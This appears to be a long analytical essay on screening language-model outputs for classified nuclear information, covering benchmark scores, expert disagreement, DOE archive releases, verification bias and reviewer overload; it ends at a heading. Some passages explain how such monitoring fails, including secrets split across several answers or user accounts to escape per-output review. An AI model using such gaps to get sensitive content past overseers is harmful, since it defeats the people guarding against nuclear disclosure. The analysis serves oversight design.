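Accuracy was a better filter before models became usually right. In the test by Ackerman and colleagues, experts rated 87.7% of the answers as mostly accurate or better, but only 17.8% as raising a safety concern. A screener who flagged every accurate answer would have flagged most of the answers, including many that raised no safety concern.

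Adding detail to correctness makes a better rule. Ackerman and colleagues give the share of answers that were accurate, complete and a safety concern (10.0%), and the share that were either a safety concern or both accurate and complete (47.6%). The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Safety concern | No real concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 10.0% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
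| Inaccurate or incomplete | 7.8% | 52.4% | 60.2% |
| All answers | 17.8% | 82.2% | 100% |

If a screener flagged every answer that was both accurate and complete, 25% of her flags would fall on answers that worried the experts, compared with 17.8% if she flagged at random. She would still miss 44% of the worrying answers, which is far from adequate for nuclear secrets. These figures also assume that she judges accuracy and completeness as well as the experts, who scored both qualities and their level of concern on the same sheet.

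Correctness is a weak sign when the facts are secret, because the screener can check an answer only against published figures, which may be wrong. Suppose every newspaper reports that 12 guards work the night shift at a storage site, but the real number is 19. The screener will judge 12 accurate and 19 a mistake, and the officials who could correct the newspapers are not allowed to. A screener who discards answers that contradict the open literature would therefore discard the output that a cleared reviewer needed to see.

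### Scores on public question sets

Companies also use test scores to decide how closely to watch a model. A model that can't answer undergraduate chemistry questions probably won't produce dangerous chemistry, so a low score is some reassurance, but a high score is harder to interpret.

The best-known test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. According to Krishna and colleagues, more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and companies developed it. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. They sorted knowledge into three levels, from general science to directly hazardous information, and wrote questions about the middle level. It covers material that is close to the hazardous information or that someone would need to learn first. They then removed questions that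 were too sensitive to release.

The public version has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cyber security, each with four possible answers. It has no nuclear section.

A model that knows the surrounding material probably knows some of the hazardous material too, or is close to it. But the test's developers removed whatever was too sensitive, so the remaining questions all fall on the public side of the boundary that a screener cares about. A screener cannot tell from even a perfect score how much of the removed material the model knows, if any.

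The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four models whose weights anyone can download:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

These scores are far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the top biology scores are too close together to rank the models by danger.

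*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) covers a model that chooses among given answers and does not write text, so it can't leak a secret in a written answer. It still matched some of the chatbots in biology, scoring 85.2%, and it scored 73.0% on chemistry and 63.4% on cyber security. Its biology score fell to 80.1% on a reworded and shorter set of questions, which suggests that part of a WMDP score may depend on how the questions are phrased.

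In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that know more also write more dangerous answers. They gave 12 commercial models 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, and separately had an AI judge score how usable the models' answers to risky requests would be. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.47, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. With only 12 models, this correlation could be due to chance. Most of the multiple-choice questions tested ordinary science, and only 304 dealt with a specific hazard.

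Knowledge scores also don't measure how readily a model will give out dangerous content. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored almost the same on knowledge, but nearly 30 points apart on a 100-point measure of resistance to repeated attempts to get such content. A company that used knowledge scores to decide how much screening each model needed would have screened them equally.

### An expert's sense of alarm

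An expert in the open literature can use all these signs at once. A physicist who has read the published histories and technical papers for twenty years can tell whether a fact is widely published or one she has never seen in print. If an answer surprises her, that is probably better evidence than a keyword or test score that the answer is close to classified knowledge.

But her surprise depends on what she has read. She may find a fluent summary of an obscure report alarming, even though the report has been public since the 1970s, and overlook a dull sentence about staffing that is classified. Other experts may find different things alarming.

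For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), Greene, Alexanian and Palmer asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to judge four real student projects that somebody might misuse. Each project received between 8 and 11 expert ratings. On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts' ratings varied at least as much as the students'. On average, two experts who read the same project agreed on only 60% of the measures the team should take.

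The experts also rated the risk lower than the students did, with an average of 2.32 out of 5 compared with 2.93. If this holds for AI outputs, less experienced screeners would tend to flag more outputs than experts would, without agreeing any better with their colleagues.

Using a panel helps less than one might expect. Two of the eight experts who answered the question wanted to stop one of the projects. If a quarter of all experts share that view, about 24% of five-person panels, or (1 − 0.25)^5, would include no one to raise the objection. However, Greene and colleagues expect groups that discuss a project to vary less than individuals.

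Jin and colleagues found much closer agreement. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 answers for harm, and their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even so, one specialist's scores averaged 36 out of 100, while the others' averaged 44 and 46. If each specialist flagged every answer they scored above 40, the first would probably flag fewer than the other two, even though all three ranked the answers in much the same order.

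The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Greene and colleagues picked projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous and surveyed people who hadn't discussed the projects. Agreement statistics tend to be higher when the cases range from trivial to alarming, because anyone can tell the extremes apart. Screeners mostly need an expert for answers that are on the topic but look routine, and these answers are more like the projects in Greene's survey than like the extreme cases.

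Researchers also handle disagreement in ways that can hide it. Before calculating results, Ackerman and colleagues dropped any score more than a quarter of the scale from the median for that answer. They report that this moved the medians by less than 2%, but a dropped score might have come from the one expert who noticed something. When two scores were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale, Gupta and colleagues brought in another expert and averaged all the scores, which keeps the dissenting score but can still obscure it.

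Better agreement among screeners would make screening more consistent, but three physicists who have read the same books may give an answer the same rating and all be wrong about how close it is to classified information.

### OpenAI's o1 evaluation

The fullest published attempt to judge a model's nuclear knowledge by these signs is in OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 model. The company used no classified information or Restricted Data, and acknowledged that this limited what it could assess.

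OpenAI relied on question sets and experts' risk ratings. The model answered 222 multiple-choice questions on general nuclear subjects, such as engineering and nonproliferation, and 87 harder ones written by an MIT fellow. Nine experts then held 42 conversations with the model and rated how risky each was. They rated four High, but OpenAI sent those to additional experts, who lowered all four ratings.

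The second review was a sensible way to catch false alarms, but it could not catch misses, because the other 38 conversations had no second reader. If nuclear experts differ as much as Greene's reviewers did, a second expert might well have rated some of them higher. The four lowered ratings are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A conversation can get the highest rating partly because its first reader was unusually strict, so a second reader will tend to rate it lower even if it is as risky as the first reader thought.

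The additional experts also worked without classified information, so they could not judge how close an answer came to a secret. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the numbers and the limitation. NNSA could use classified knowledge when it assessed Claude, but its findings remain unpublished.

OpenAI has since given nuclear risk lower priority. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) divides dangerous abilities into those the company tests for in each major release and those it is still researching. It puts nuclear and radiological threats in the research group, which is for abilities that don't meet all of its criteria for regular tracking. One criterion is that the company can measure the ability with tests that closely follow the potential harm, which is difficult to do for a nuclear threat using only open information. If the risk grows, the framework suggests strengthening safeguards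 in consultation with the US government, allowing for "the complexity of classified information handling."

The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) follows the same division. It rates the new models on biological and chemical risk, cyber security and self-improvement, but not on nuclear risk.

Some people who hold the classified knowledge that screeners lack have access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI has installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers across the NNSA laboratories. The company describes this as support for scientific and technical research, which is different from checking what ChatGPT tells the public.

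## Missed outputs and why they stay hidden

When a screener flags a harmless output, a cleared reviewer soon finds the mistake, but nobody finds out when the screener passes a sensitive one. A company can therefore count its false alarms, but it usually can't say how many sensitive outputs its screeners miss or what those outputs look like.

The best evidence on what people miss comes from paper archives. A 1995 executive order led US agencies to declassify their old records in bulk, and Congress grew worried that they were releasing nuclear secrets too. Congress authorized the Department of Energy to re-read pages that other agencies had already released and required the department to report what it found. At least 25 reports followed, from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) to its *Twenty-Fifth Report*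 (2007). Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite the name. It is information about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as how many the country had and where it kept them.

### Outputs that look routine

A sensitive document can look like ordinary paperwork. The twelfth report from the U.S. Department of Energy lists 66 State Department documents, in eleven collections, that should have stayed secret. All eleven collections revealed storage locations for nuclear weapons, but only one page in the 66 documents contained Restricted Data, so a reader looking for weapons science would have found almost nothing. Storage sites were the most common disclosure in other batches too, according to *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* (Aftergood, 2006).

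The classified material also took up little of each document. The 489 documents in the twelfth report ran to 4,886 pages, of which 574 were classified, so the average document had about ten pages, about one of which was classified. A long answer from a model might similarly spend nine paragraphs on the history of an alliance and put one classified fact in the tenth. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, such an answer would fall into group 2 (on the topic, looks routine) or group 3 (off the topic), which together hold 20 of the 40 sensitive outputs.

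### Outputs with no warning label

Archive reviewers can look for the markings that classified papers are supposed to carry, but these were often wrong or missing. This was true of 470 of the 489 documents in the U.S. Department of Energy's twelfth report and all nine records in its twenty-first report.

DOE wrote only that the bad markings "may have contributed" to the releases. That caution is sensible because nobody reported how many of the correctly withheld documents were also badly marked. If most old papers are, a high share of bad markings among the missed documents proves little. The cause is clearer in one case from the first report. Officials had protected a set of files as ordinary national security information, presumed that it held no Restricted Data, and opened it to the public with Restricted Data inside.

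Correct markings didn't always help either. In the twenty-fifth report, 208 of the 515 documents had no marking fault, and agencies had released them anyway. Of the 25 documents in the *Second Report* (1999), 22 were marked Secret and one Top Secret. Some of these misses were probably clerical. The *Fourth Report* (2001) notes that two documents were released during later handling of the records, after the declassification review. An AI company could miss an output in the same way if a screener flags it but the file never reaches the reviewer.

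If a model's training data included a page with correct classification markings, the model would probably restate the content without the markings.

### Answers that are sensitive only together

Under the rule of classification by compilation, Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone and that meets the usual standard for secrecy. In the *Progressive* case, one article combined all the public ideas, but a chatbot can spread the pieces over many outputs so that no single output is sensitive.

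Suppose again that a storage site has 19 guards on the night shift and that the number is Secret. On Monday one tester learns from a model that the site has three gates. On Tuesday another learns from it that four guards stand at each gate after dark, and on Wednesday a third learns that seven more patrol the fence. Anyone with all three answers can calculate the number of guards as 3 × 4 + 7 = 19. But a different screener reads each answer and sees only an ordinary fact about a gate or a fence.

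The classification guide doesn't help a reviewer unless he sees the related answers together. If one screener flags Tuesday's answer, the reviewer checks it against the guide, finds no rule about guards per gate and lets it go without ever seeing the other two.

A company also cannot check every combination of outputs. Ten thousand outputs make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. The company can review whole conversations instead of single answers, or everything one user has asked in a month. That would catch a person who collects the pieces in order, but not one who uses several accounts.

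It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. DOE's first report warns that small disclosures can help intelligence services that use "mosaic and compilation techniques," but its unclassified pages give no example. A person who can pick the right three answers out of 10,000 probably knows a good deal already, so the danger is smaller with casual users and more plausible with a foreign intelligence service, which has analysts who can pick them out.

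### A pathway that no open source describes

A model can also describe a method that appears only in classified files. For example, every published account might say that a site ships its waste by road or rail, while a model writes that it goes by barge. A screener who searches for the barge finds nothing, and cannot tell whether the model made it up or the claim is true and secret.

Models make up plausible details so often that a screener who dismisses unsupported claims as invented will be right nearly every time. The longer she works, the more reliable this habit will seem. She will also dismiss the rare claim that is true, and since nobody will tell her about the mistake, she has no reason to change.

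The cleared reviewer would recognize the barge at once. If the pathway were new to the government as well, he would know that no file covered it, and he would have the subject knowledge to judge whether it could work. The screener can't tell whether a pathway is new to everyone or only to the public.

A miss of this kind probably does less harm in a chatbot than in an archive. In its first report, DOE points out that official documents are more valuable than other sources because they confirm what a foreign government has learned elsewhere. A chatbot's claim about a barge doesn't confirm anything, and the user is as unsure of it as the screener is. But a user who can check the claim himself gains something the open literature didn't offer.

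### What the Department of Energy found in the archives

DOE's counts vary enormously between reports. The table adds the *Third Report* (2001) and the *Thirteenth Report* (2003) to reports mentioned above.

| Report | Pages re-read | Classified pages found | Found per million pages | Documents with faulty markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 100 million | 840 | 8 | 225 of 288 |
| 4th | 28 million | 60 | 2 | 9 of 20 |
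| 12th | 1.28 million | 574 | 448 | 470 of 489 |
| 13th | 1.27 million | 175 | 138 | 103 of 109 |
| 21st | 2.59 million | 9 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| 25th | 4.03 million | 1,193 | 296 | 307 of 515 |

The fourth column does not reliably measure how careful the original reviewers were. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) called the twenty-first report's result a "vanishingly small error rate," the lowest since the search began. Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006) covered the next report, which came three months later. DOE had re-read about 465,000 pages and found 736 classified ones, a rate about 450 times as high.

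The *Twenty-Third Report* (2006) found 38 classified pages among 719,040, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Some 2006 Leftovers* suggested that the search had reached diminishing returns. Six months after the twenty-third report, the twenty-fifth found 1,193 classified pages.

These swings come mostly from which records DOE chose to review, so a trend drawn through the table would mostly reflect those choices. The twenty-first report covered microfilm. In the twelfth, a single Army collection supplied 338 of the 489 documents. According to the fourth report, DOE's immediate aim was to survey the open files and find the series most at risk. That probably explains why the early reports covered so many pages, and why yields rose once DOE concentrated on the worst series.

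Even with identical boxes, the reports would not give a detection rate. Calculating one requires both the number of classified pages that reviewers let through and the number they correctly withheld, and the reports give only the first. The reviewers covered by the twelfth report let through 574 pages. They caught 99.4% of the classified pages if they correctly withheld 100,000 others, but only half if they withheld 574. The 574 is also a minimum, since DOE's own readers may have overlooked some.

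The fourth column measures the share of released material that should have stayed secret, which can be tiny even when detection is poor. In the 10,000-output example, a screener who flags only group 1 passes 9,800 outputs, of which 20 are sensitive. Those 20 are only 0.2% of what she passed, but they are half of all the sensitive outputs.

What counts as a miss is also disputed. DOE judged old pages by current guidance, and most of what it withdrew concerned the numbers and locations of weapons, not their design. Burr (2006), in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, objects that officials were by then blacking out Cold War missile totals that four secretaries of defense had published. Some of the pages in the table probably counted as misses under the law but did no harm.

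DOE seldom found signs that anyone had used the released pages. Its first audit covered about 948,000 pages and found roughly 14,890 that agencies had released in error. There was compelling evidence in only one case that a researcher had obtained and used the information, which concerned the deployment of weapons abroad in the early 1950s. Three documents from the third report had reached the internet. The nine records in the twenty-first report were opened to the public between 1996 and 1998, and apparently nobody noticed them until DOE looked.

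### Why clearances did not prevent these misses

The people who released these pages worked for the State Department, the armed services and the National Archives. They must have held clearances to open the boxes, but many lacked the knowledge to recognize nuclear information in a diplomatic cable or an Army memo. In response, DOE had trained nearly 2,000 reviewers at other agencies by late 2003.

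According to the second report, DOE's own personnel had made none of the releases. But DOE was searching records that other agencies had reviewed, so this is weaker evidence for the value of expertise than it seems. The correctly marked documents also point to haste or bad handling as a second cause, since a reviewer can recognize a "Secret" marking without knowing any physics. The counts can't separate this cause from a lack of expertise.

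### The captured Iraqi documents

The online archive of captured Iraqi documents, which the U.S. government took down in 2006, is a public case of the same mistake. The office of John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, began posting the documents on March 16 of that year, after Republicans in Congress had pressed for their release. Andrew Card, the former White House chief of staff, recalled in CBS News' *U.S. Reportedly Put Key Nuke Data Online* that Negroponte had warned "we don't know what's in these documents."

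Three weeks later, a member of his staff described the review to a House subcommittee. According to the transcript, *The Iraqi Documents* (House Committee on International Relations, 2006), linguists with clearances read the documents and made recommendations to a government analyst, who decided whether to release them. The official confirmed to a congressman that only the analyst's approval was necessary. The policy was to lean towards release. The official was answering questions about papers on Russia, so nuclear papers may have been handled differently, but the procedure he described did not include review by a nuclear specialist.

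The people who noticed the problem had something to compare the documents with. In April, Demetrius Perricos, who led the United Nations inspectors for Iraq, objected to a file on the country's chemical weapons program, and Negroponte's office removed it about a week later. Kerr writes in *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist* that Iraq had given the inspectors the same file years before.

In October, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, the weapons laboratory, complained about nuclear papers on the site. Their complaint went to NNSA and then to Negroponte's office, which took down two papers. But the warning "stayed at the mid-levels," according to an unnamed official quoted in Reuters' *US scientists protested Web site nuclear data* (2006). The site remained open until November 2, when Negroponte's office suspended it after the New York Times asked about it.

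People disagreed at once about how serious the release was. Reuters' *Website said to have A-bomb directions* reports that nuclear experts told the Times that the documents, about a dozen in all, went further than anything else publicly available. A. Bryan Siebert, a former Energy Department official, called the release very irresponsible, but a senior official told the newspaper that the papers were a road map that helps "only if you already have a car."

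An editorial in The Washington Times (2006) reasoned that the papers could help Iran or terrorists only if Iraq's old program had been well ahead of theirs, and Aftergood was sceptical too. The argument was also partisan. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Access to Saddam-era documents cut* (2006), Republicans said the papers proved how dangerous Saddam Hussein had been, while Democrats called the release a reckless political ploy.

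An outsider can't settle this, for the same reason a screener can't. The case also concerns hazard more than US classification, because the documents were Iraqi. But on either view, the reviewers passed the papers without knowing there was a judgment to make, so the experts were not overruling an earlier judgment.

The misses were discovered because the pages were online, where inspectors and laboratory scientists could read them. No Livermore scientist will come across a test output that an AI screener has passed.

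### Why a two-tier screen cannot see its own misses

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. If only patients with suspicious scans have biopsies, doctors learn how often a suspicious scan is right but not how many tumors the scans missed.

A cleared reviewer who reads only flagged outputs is in the same position. Suppose the screener flags the 200 outputs in group 1 and he finds that 20 are sensitive. Here are three situations that would look identical to him:

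| Sensitive outputs she passed | Flags he confirms | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 200 | 10% | 100% |
| 20 | 20 of 200 | 10% | 50% |
| 380 | 20 of 200 | 10% | 5% |

He can measure precision exactly, but the detection rate could have almost any value. OpenAI's o1 evaluation had the same gap, because only conversations rated High got a second reading. A company could run this screen for ten years and collect thousands of confirmed flags without learning which row of the table applied to it.

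Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It requires the reviewer to check some of the outputs that the screener passed. Let N₁ be the number of flagged outputs and s₁ the share of them that prove sensitive. Let N₀ be the number of unflagged outputs and s₀ the share that prove sensitive among those he checks. Then:

detection rate = s₁N₁ / (s₁N₁ + s₀N₀)

Suppose he checks 980 of the 9,800 unflagged outputs and finds 2 sensitive ones. Because he checked only a tenth of the outputs she passed, the estimated total is 20 misses. She also has 20 confirmed flags, so her estimated detection rate is 20 / (20 + 20), or 50%. An analyst who forgot to scale up the 2 misses would calculate 20 of 22 and wrongly report 91%.

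His choice of the 980 may depend on things the company has recorded, such as whether she flagged an output and which group it was in, as long as the calculation accounts for them. Beyond that, the correction assumes that his choice is unrelated to whether an output is sensitive, which random selection guarantees.

Other ways of choosing the sample can produce badly wrong estimates. If the screener picks 980 outputs that made her uneasy, they might all come from group 2, where 1% are sensitive. The reviewer would then find about 10. Applying the formula to all 9,800 would give an estimate of 98 misses and a detection rate of 17%, when the true rate is 50%. Estimating each group separately would correct part of the error. It would give the right figure of 18 misses for group 2, but no estimate for group 3, because the sample included nothing from that group.

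If the reviewer checks no unflagged outputs, s₀ is zero divided by zero and the formula can't be used.

### Reading a sample of what the screener passed

Random checks are simple in principle, but sensitive outputs are so rare that a small sample will often find none. With 20 among 9,800, each one has about a 5% chance of landing in a random sample of 500. The chance that all 20 stay out of it is about:

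(1 − 500/9,800)²⁰ ≈ 0.35

So a reviewer who reads 500 unflagged outputs, more than twice as many as the screener flagged, has about a 35% chance of finding no missed outputs. He needs to read about 1,360 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A sample with no sensitive outputs is also less reassuring than it appears. If a sample of 500 contains none, the pile could still hold as many as 57, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The screener could then have caught as few as 20 out of 77, or 26%. Finding none in a sample of 1,360 would only show that the screener probably catches at least half. Showing a detection rate above 90% would require a sample of about 6,200 with none.

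The screener can save time by sampling where he expects trouble. Group 2 has 18 sensitive outputs among 1,800, so about 275 random picks from it give him a 95% chance of finding one, with a fifth of the work. But he learns nothing about group 3. He sorts outputs into groups by his own signs, and the misses that would surprise everybody are the ones where those signs mislead him. A sensible plan would put most of the reading into group 2 and a little into group 3, and acknowledge that the estimate for group 3 will be poor, because even 1,000 random picks there have less than a one-in-four chance of including either of its two sensitive outputs.

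DOE did something similar in the archives during the quarter covered by its twelfth report, when it checked 813,000 newly declassified pages before their public release and found 45 documents that agencies had declassified in error. For the thirteenth report, it checked 45 collections and found no errors in 40 of them and one wrongly declassified document in each of four others. Because errors cluster like this, a sample needs to be spread out. A company that checked every output from one week, rather than a random sample from the whole year, could easily pick a week with no errors.

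By August 2006, DOE had spent nearly $22 million re-reading 204 million pages, or about $3,300 for each classified page it withdrew, according to figures from Burr that Aftergood quotes. A company doing this kind of review would need the time of cleared reviewers, which is harder to get than funding.

Sampling is most practical for outputs that a company's own testers produce. To sample conversations with the public, the company would have to give the government a random selection of what its users had written, nearly all of it innocent.

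### Planting test items

Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and counting how many the screeners spot. An AI company could do the same by slipping known items into a screener's queue. The test would work even though real cases are rare, because the company decides how many items to plant.

A reviewer can't legally show a real secret to an uncleared screener, but he can plant a decoy, which in principle works just as well. The screener responds only to what she can see, so if she flags a description with a false number of guards, she would also have flagged one with the true number.

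It is hard to write decoys that resemble the outputs a model really produces. Suppose an expert writes 40 and, because alarming examples come to mind first, makes 30 look alarming (group 1) and 10 look routine or off topic (group 2). A screener who flags only group 1 will score 75%, but her true detection rate is 50%, because half of the real sensitive outputs belong to group 2. To correct the mixture, the expert needs to know what the missed outputs look like, and he can learn that only by reading a random sample of them.

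Even with a perfect mixture of 40 decoys, a score of 75% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Decoys also test for some kinds of miss better than others. To test for compilation, for example, the expert would have to spread the pieces among several screeners and see whether anyone put them together.

The choice of decoys can reveal what is classified. If every decoy concerned the number of guards and the screener later learned which items were decoys, she could infer that the number of guards is classified. The expert would need to add decoys on unclassified subjects and never tell her which were which. He could report her score, but he couldn't go through her mistakes with her.

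That limit applies to real misses too. When DOE found classified pages, it told the agencies which documents contained them and put the details in a classified appendix. The published versions leave out even the names of the collections, and an uncleared screener can see only what the public can. If the reviewer finds two misses in a sample of 980, he can tell her the count but can't return the outputs, so she never again sees the examples that could teach her the most. About the safest advice he can give her without explaining why is to flag more.

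## Over-flagging and the load on cleared reviewers

A screener who follows the advice to flag more will probably flag by topic, because she can see that two answers are both about warheads but can't tell which comes closer to a secret. In the example of 10,000 outputs, she would send cleared reviewers all 2,000 in groups 1 and 2, of which 38 are sensitive.

### When flagging by topic makes sense

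The earlier threshold counted only the burden of needless reviews. If every review counts, flagging is worthwhile when the chance that an output is sensitive (p) times the harm of a miss (M) exceeds the burden of one review. To justify flagging group 1, the harm of a miss must then exceed the burden of 10 reviews. The figure is 100 reviews for group 2 and 4,000 for group 3.

If a review costs $100, flagging everything on the topic is worthwhile when a miss does more than $10,000 of damage, and reading even group 3 is worthwhile when a miss does more than $400,000. Someone who thinks a leaked weapons secret could cost far more than that will want to flag almost everything, and their arithmetic will be correct.

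The Department of Energy accepted a much lower hit rate when it reviewed archives. It read about 30,000 pages for each classified page it withdrew, at a cost of about 11 cents a page.

### When the reviewers run out of time

The threshold is valid only if the company can always get another review at the same price. Cleared reviewers are scarce, so the number of outputs they can read is roughly fixed. OpenAI could get a second reading of every High rating in its o1 evaluation because there were only four.

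Suppose the reviewer can read 300 of the 10,000 outputs.

| What the screener flags | How he chooses what to read | Outputs he reads | Sensitive outputs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Reads all of them | 200 | 20 |
| Groups 1 and 2 | At random | 300 | About 6 |
| Groups 1 and 2 | Group 1 first | 300 | About 21 |
| Everything | At random | 300 | About 1 |

If the screener flags both groups and the cleared reviewer reads 300 of the 2,000 outputs at random, he reaches only about 6 of the 38 sensitive ones (300 × 38 / 2,000 = 5.7). That is 14 fewer than he would have read if she had flagged only group 1. To make up the difference, he would need to read about 1,050 outputs.

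The screener's detection rate doesn't show the damage from over-flagging, because it counts an output as detected once she flags it. By that measure, she has caught 95% of the sensitive outputs, but cleared reviewers have read only 14% of them.

If the queue is already longer than the reviewer can read and he picks from it at random, flagging another output raises the number of sensitive outputs he can expect to find only if that output is more likely to be sensitive than the average one in the queue. If it is less likely, the flag lowers that number. Suppose group 1 and 100 outputs from group 2 exactly fill his time. About 7% of that queue is sensitive, while any further output from group 2 has a 1% chance of being sensitive. If the screener flagged 17 more of them, the reviewer could expect to find about one fewer sensitive output.

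The shortfall also accumulates. If the screener sends 2,000 flags every week and the reviewer reads 300, the backlog grows by 1,700 a week, and after ten weeks he would need more than a year to clear it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues generally that human review becomes nominal when the volume of material persistently exceeds the capacity to review it. One of its conditions is that people can produce more output easily while review capacity grows slowly, which is plainly true of language models and cleared specialists.

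### Ranking the queue

Most of the loss in the table disappears if the reviewer starts with group 1. He can do this if the screener attaches a rough probability to each flag, or just marks it "alarming" or "routine." Over-flagging then makes him miss almost no additional sensitive outputs, because he reviews the extra flags after the more likely ones.

He still reads only 100 of the 1,800 outputs in group 2, and the other 1,700 contain about 17 sensitive ones. If the screener's log lists those 1,700 as "referred to government specialists," her company may believe somebody has checked them.

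Ranking is also only as good as the signs it relies on. US police forces have this problem with the reports that technology platforms must file about child sexual abuse material. Stanford's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* found that officers were overwhelmed by the volume, but that the core difficulty was deciding which reports to pursue. Of two reports that each describe one person uploading one file, one may lead nowhere and the other to a child in danger. The outputs within group 2 also look alike to an uncleared screener, who therefore cannot rank them better than chance.

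### Who takes the blame

A screener's employer has reason to be angry if she passes a secret but little reason to mind if she flags a homework answer. The economist Előd Takáts studied this imbalance in banking. US banks must report suspicious transfers to the government, which fines them for failing to report money laundering but never for reporting an innocent customer. AmSouth Bank, for instance, paid $50 million for such a failure.

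*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that sees an imperfect signal about each transfer and a government that sees only whether the bank filed a report. Suppose that 10% of transfers are money laundering and the signal is right 80% of the time. If the bank reports only the transfers that look suspicious, 31% of its reports concern real laundering. If the fine for failing to report laundering is so high that the bank reports every transfer, the figure falls to 10%, and the government knows no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

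US data fitted this prediction. Fines rose over the decade before the paper, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more and more reports. Money-laundering prosecutions fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. This is suggestive, but prosecutors may also have had other priorities after 2001.

The effect could reverse in AI screening, because a screener's misses usually stay hidden, whereas a prosecution exposes a bank's mistake. Suppose that taking the blame for a miss is 5,000 times as unpleasant for a screener as filing a flag. If her employer were certain to discover every miss, she would flag anything with more than a 0.02% chance of being sensitive, which includes group 3. If only one miss in 100 were discovered, her threshold would be 2%, and she would flag only group 1. A screener will therefore flag too much if she worries about a scandal, but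 may flag too little if she has noticed that nobody checks.

Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, since every report dilutes the value of the others. A company could get a similar effect by giving each screener a weekly limit on flags. The limit would make her choose which outputs to flag, but it would also cause misses in a week when the model produced an unusual number of sensitive outputs. Asking her to rank her flags seems safer. She would have to rank them against each other, because a screener who fears blame can mark every flag "urgent."

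### Reviewers who mostly see harmless outputs

Even a reviewer with enough time may miss more of the real hazards when nearly everything he reads is harmless. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and most of the evidence comes from people searching images for rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

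In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "not there," by about 1.8 standard deviations, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other things, so tiredness is probably not the main cause. People demand more evidence before they say yes, and on one leading account they also stop searching sooner. A reviewer who stopped early might read only two pages of a long answer whose only classified fact is on the ninth.

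Expertise did not reliably protect against the effect, since radiologists and airport screeners shifted about as much as novices. The true effect is probably smaller than the average, because the largest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed to include them.

Getting more opinions doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students classified pictures of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because voting magnifies whichever answer most people favor.

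In the 10,000-output example, 10% of the outputs the reviewer reads are sensitive if the screener flags only group 1, and 1.9% are if she also flags group 2. Suppose he misses 10% of the sensitive outputs he reads in the first case and 30% in the second. With time to read everything flagged, he would find 18 from group 1 alone and about 27 from both groups. Flagging both groups is still better, and would be until he missed more than half of the sensitive outputs in the larger queue. The higher miss rate reduces the benefit of over-flagging but probably doesn't cancel it, whereas a shortage of time can.

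None of these experiments tested people reading technical prose, and some related work suggests the opposite. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items along a continuous range without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they had previously excluded. Judging how close an answer comes to a secret is arguably more like this sorting task than like finding a knife in a suitcase. A reviewer who rarely sees anything sensitive might therefore start to call ordinary answers sensitive.

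Feedback seems to determine which way people's judgments shift. Telling people after every item whether they were right increased the shift towards "not there", presumably because it kept reminding them that targets were rare. But Epping and colleagues found that feedback can also reduce misses if it comes from a different mixture of cases. In their contests with 290 users of a medical labeling app, users got feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. Only 20% of the other images showed cancerous cells. Users missed fewer of these when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did, but they also raised more false alarms.

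An agency could plant test items among the outputs a cleared reviewer reads, since it can legally show him real sensitive outputs and tell him when he misses one. If 100 of the 300 outputs he reads were planted, 50 of them sensitive, he would still have time for all of group 1. About 23% of what he read would then be sensitive, compared with 10% without the planted items.

The same experiment supports asking for probabilities instead of a yes or no. With the 20% feedback, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine users missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When users gave probabilities, which the researchers then corrected using the images with known answers, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with false alarms at around 3%. An agency that wanted a ranked queue would also need probabilities.

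### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5.1

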